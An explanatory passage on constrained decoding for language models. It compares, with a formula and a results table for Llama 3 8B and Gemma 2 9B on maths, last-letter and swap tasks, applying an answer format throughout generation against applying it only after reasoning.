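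If *x* is the question, *r* the reasoning, *a* the answer and *F* the required format, the probability of an answer is then

$$p(a \mid x, F) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r, F)$$

If the constraint applied from the start, the first factor would be $p(r \mid x, F)$, so the format would affect the reasoning as well as the answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), on joining the last letters of several words, and on puzzles about people who swap objects or partners. "Extracted" means that a second, larger model picked the answer out of the free text.

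| Task and model | Free text | Constrained throughout | Extracted | Constrained after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama | 66.2 | 48.9 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma | 82.7 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Last letters, Llama | 41.9 | 28.0 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Last letters, Gemma | 9.3 | 39.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| Swaps, Llama | 1.0 | 15.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |
| Swaps, Gemma | 10.0 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 50.5 |

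The gain over free text comes from the scoring. The reasoning was identical in both cases, but the program that scored free text looked for a phrase such as "answer is:" and missed answers in any other form. Comparing the second and fourth columns reveals more about the effect of constraints. Delaying the constraint raised Llama's mathematics score by 29 points but Gemma's by less than 3, and it made no difference to Gemma on the swapping puzzles. How much an early constraint hurts therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

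The switch also has to come at the right moment. In a variant where an opening curly bracket could also trigger the mask, the model sometimes used that bracket while still reasoning. The mask then cut the reasoning short, and accuracy in mathematics fell by more than 30%. CRANE, an earlier method, switches back and forth during the reasoning, applying a grammar to marked expressions. Nguyen and colleagues found that this could prevent a model from using a function it needed, such as rounding.

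These experiments tested answer formats, not required words. The same arrangement could let the booking assistant work out what the customer asked for before a search forces the name and time into its reply. The reasoning can still be wrong, though. In one published example, a model had to track who was dancing with whom after five changes of partner. It got several of the intermediate partners wrong but still named the last one correctly, and the constrained step converted that name into the correct option, "A".
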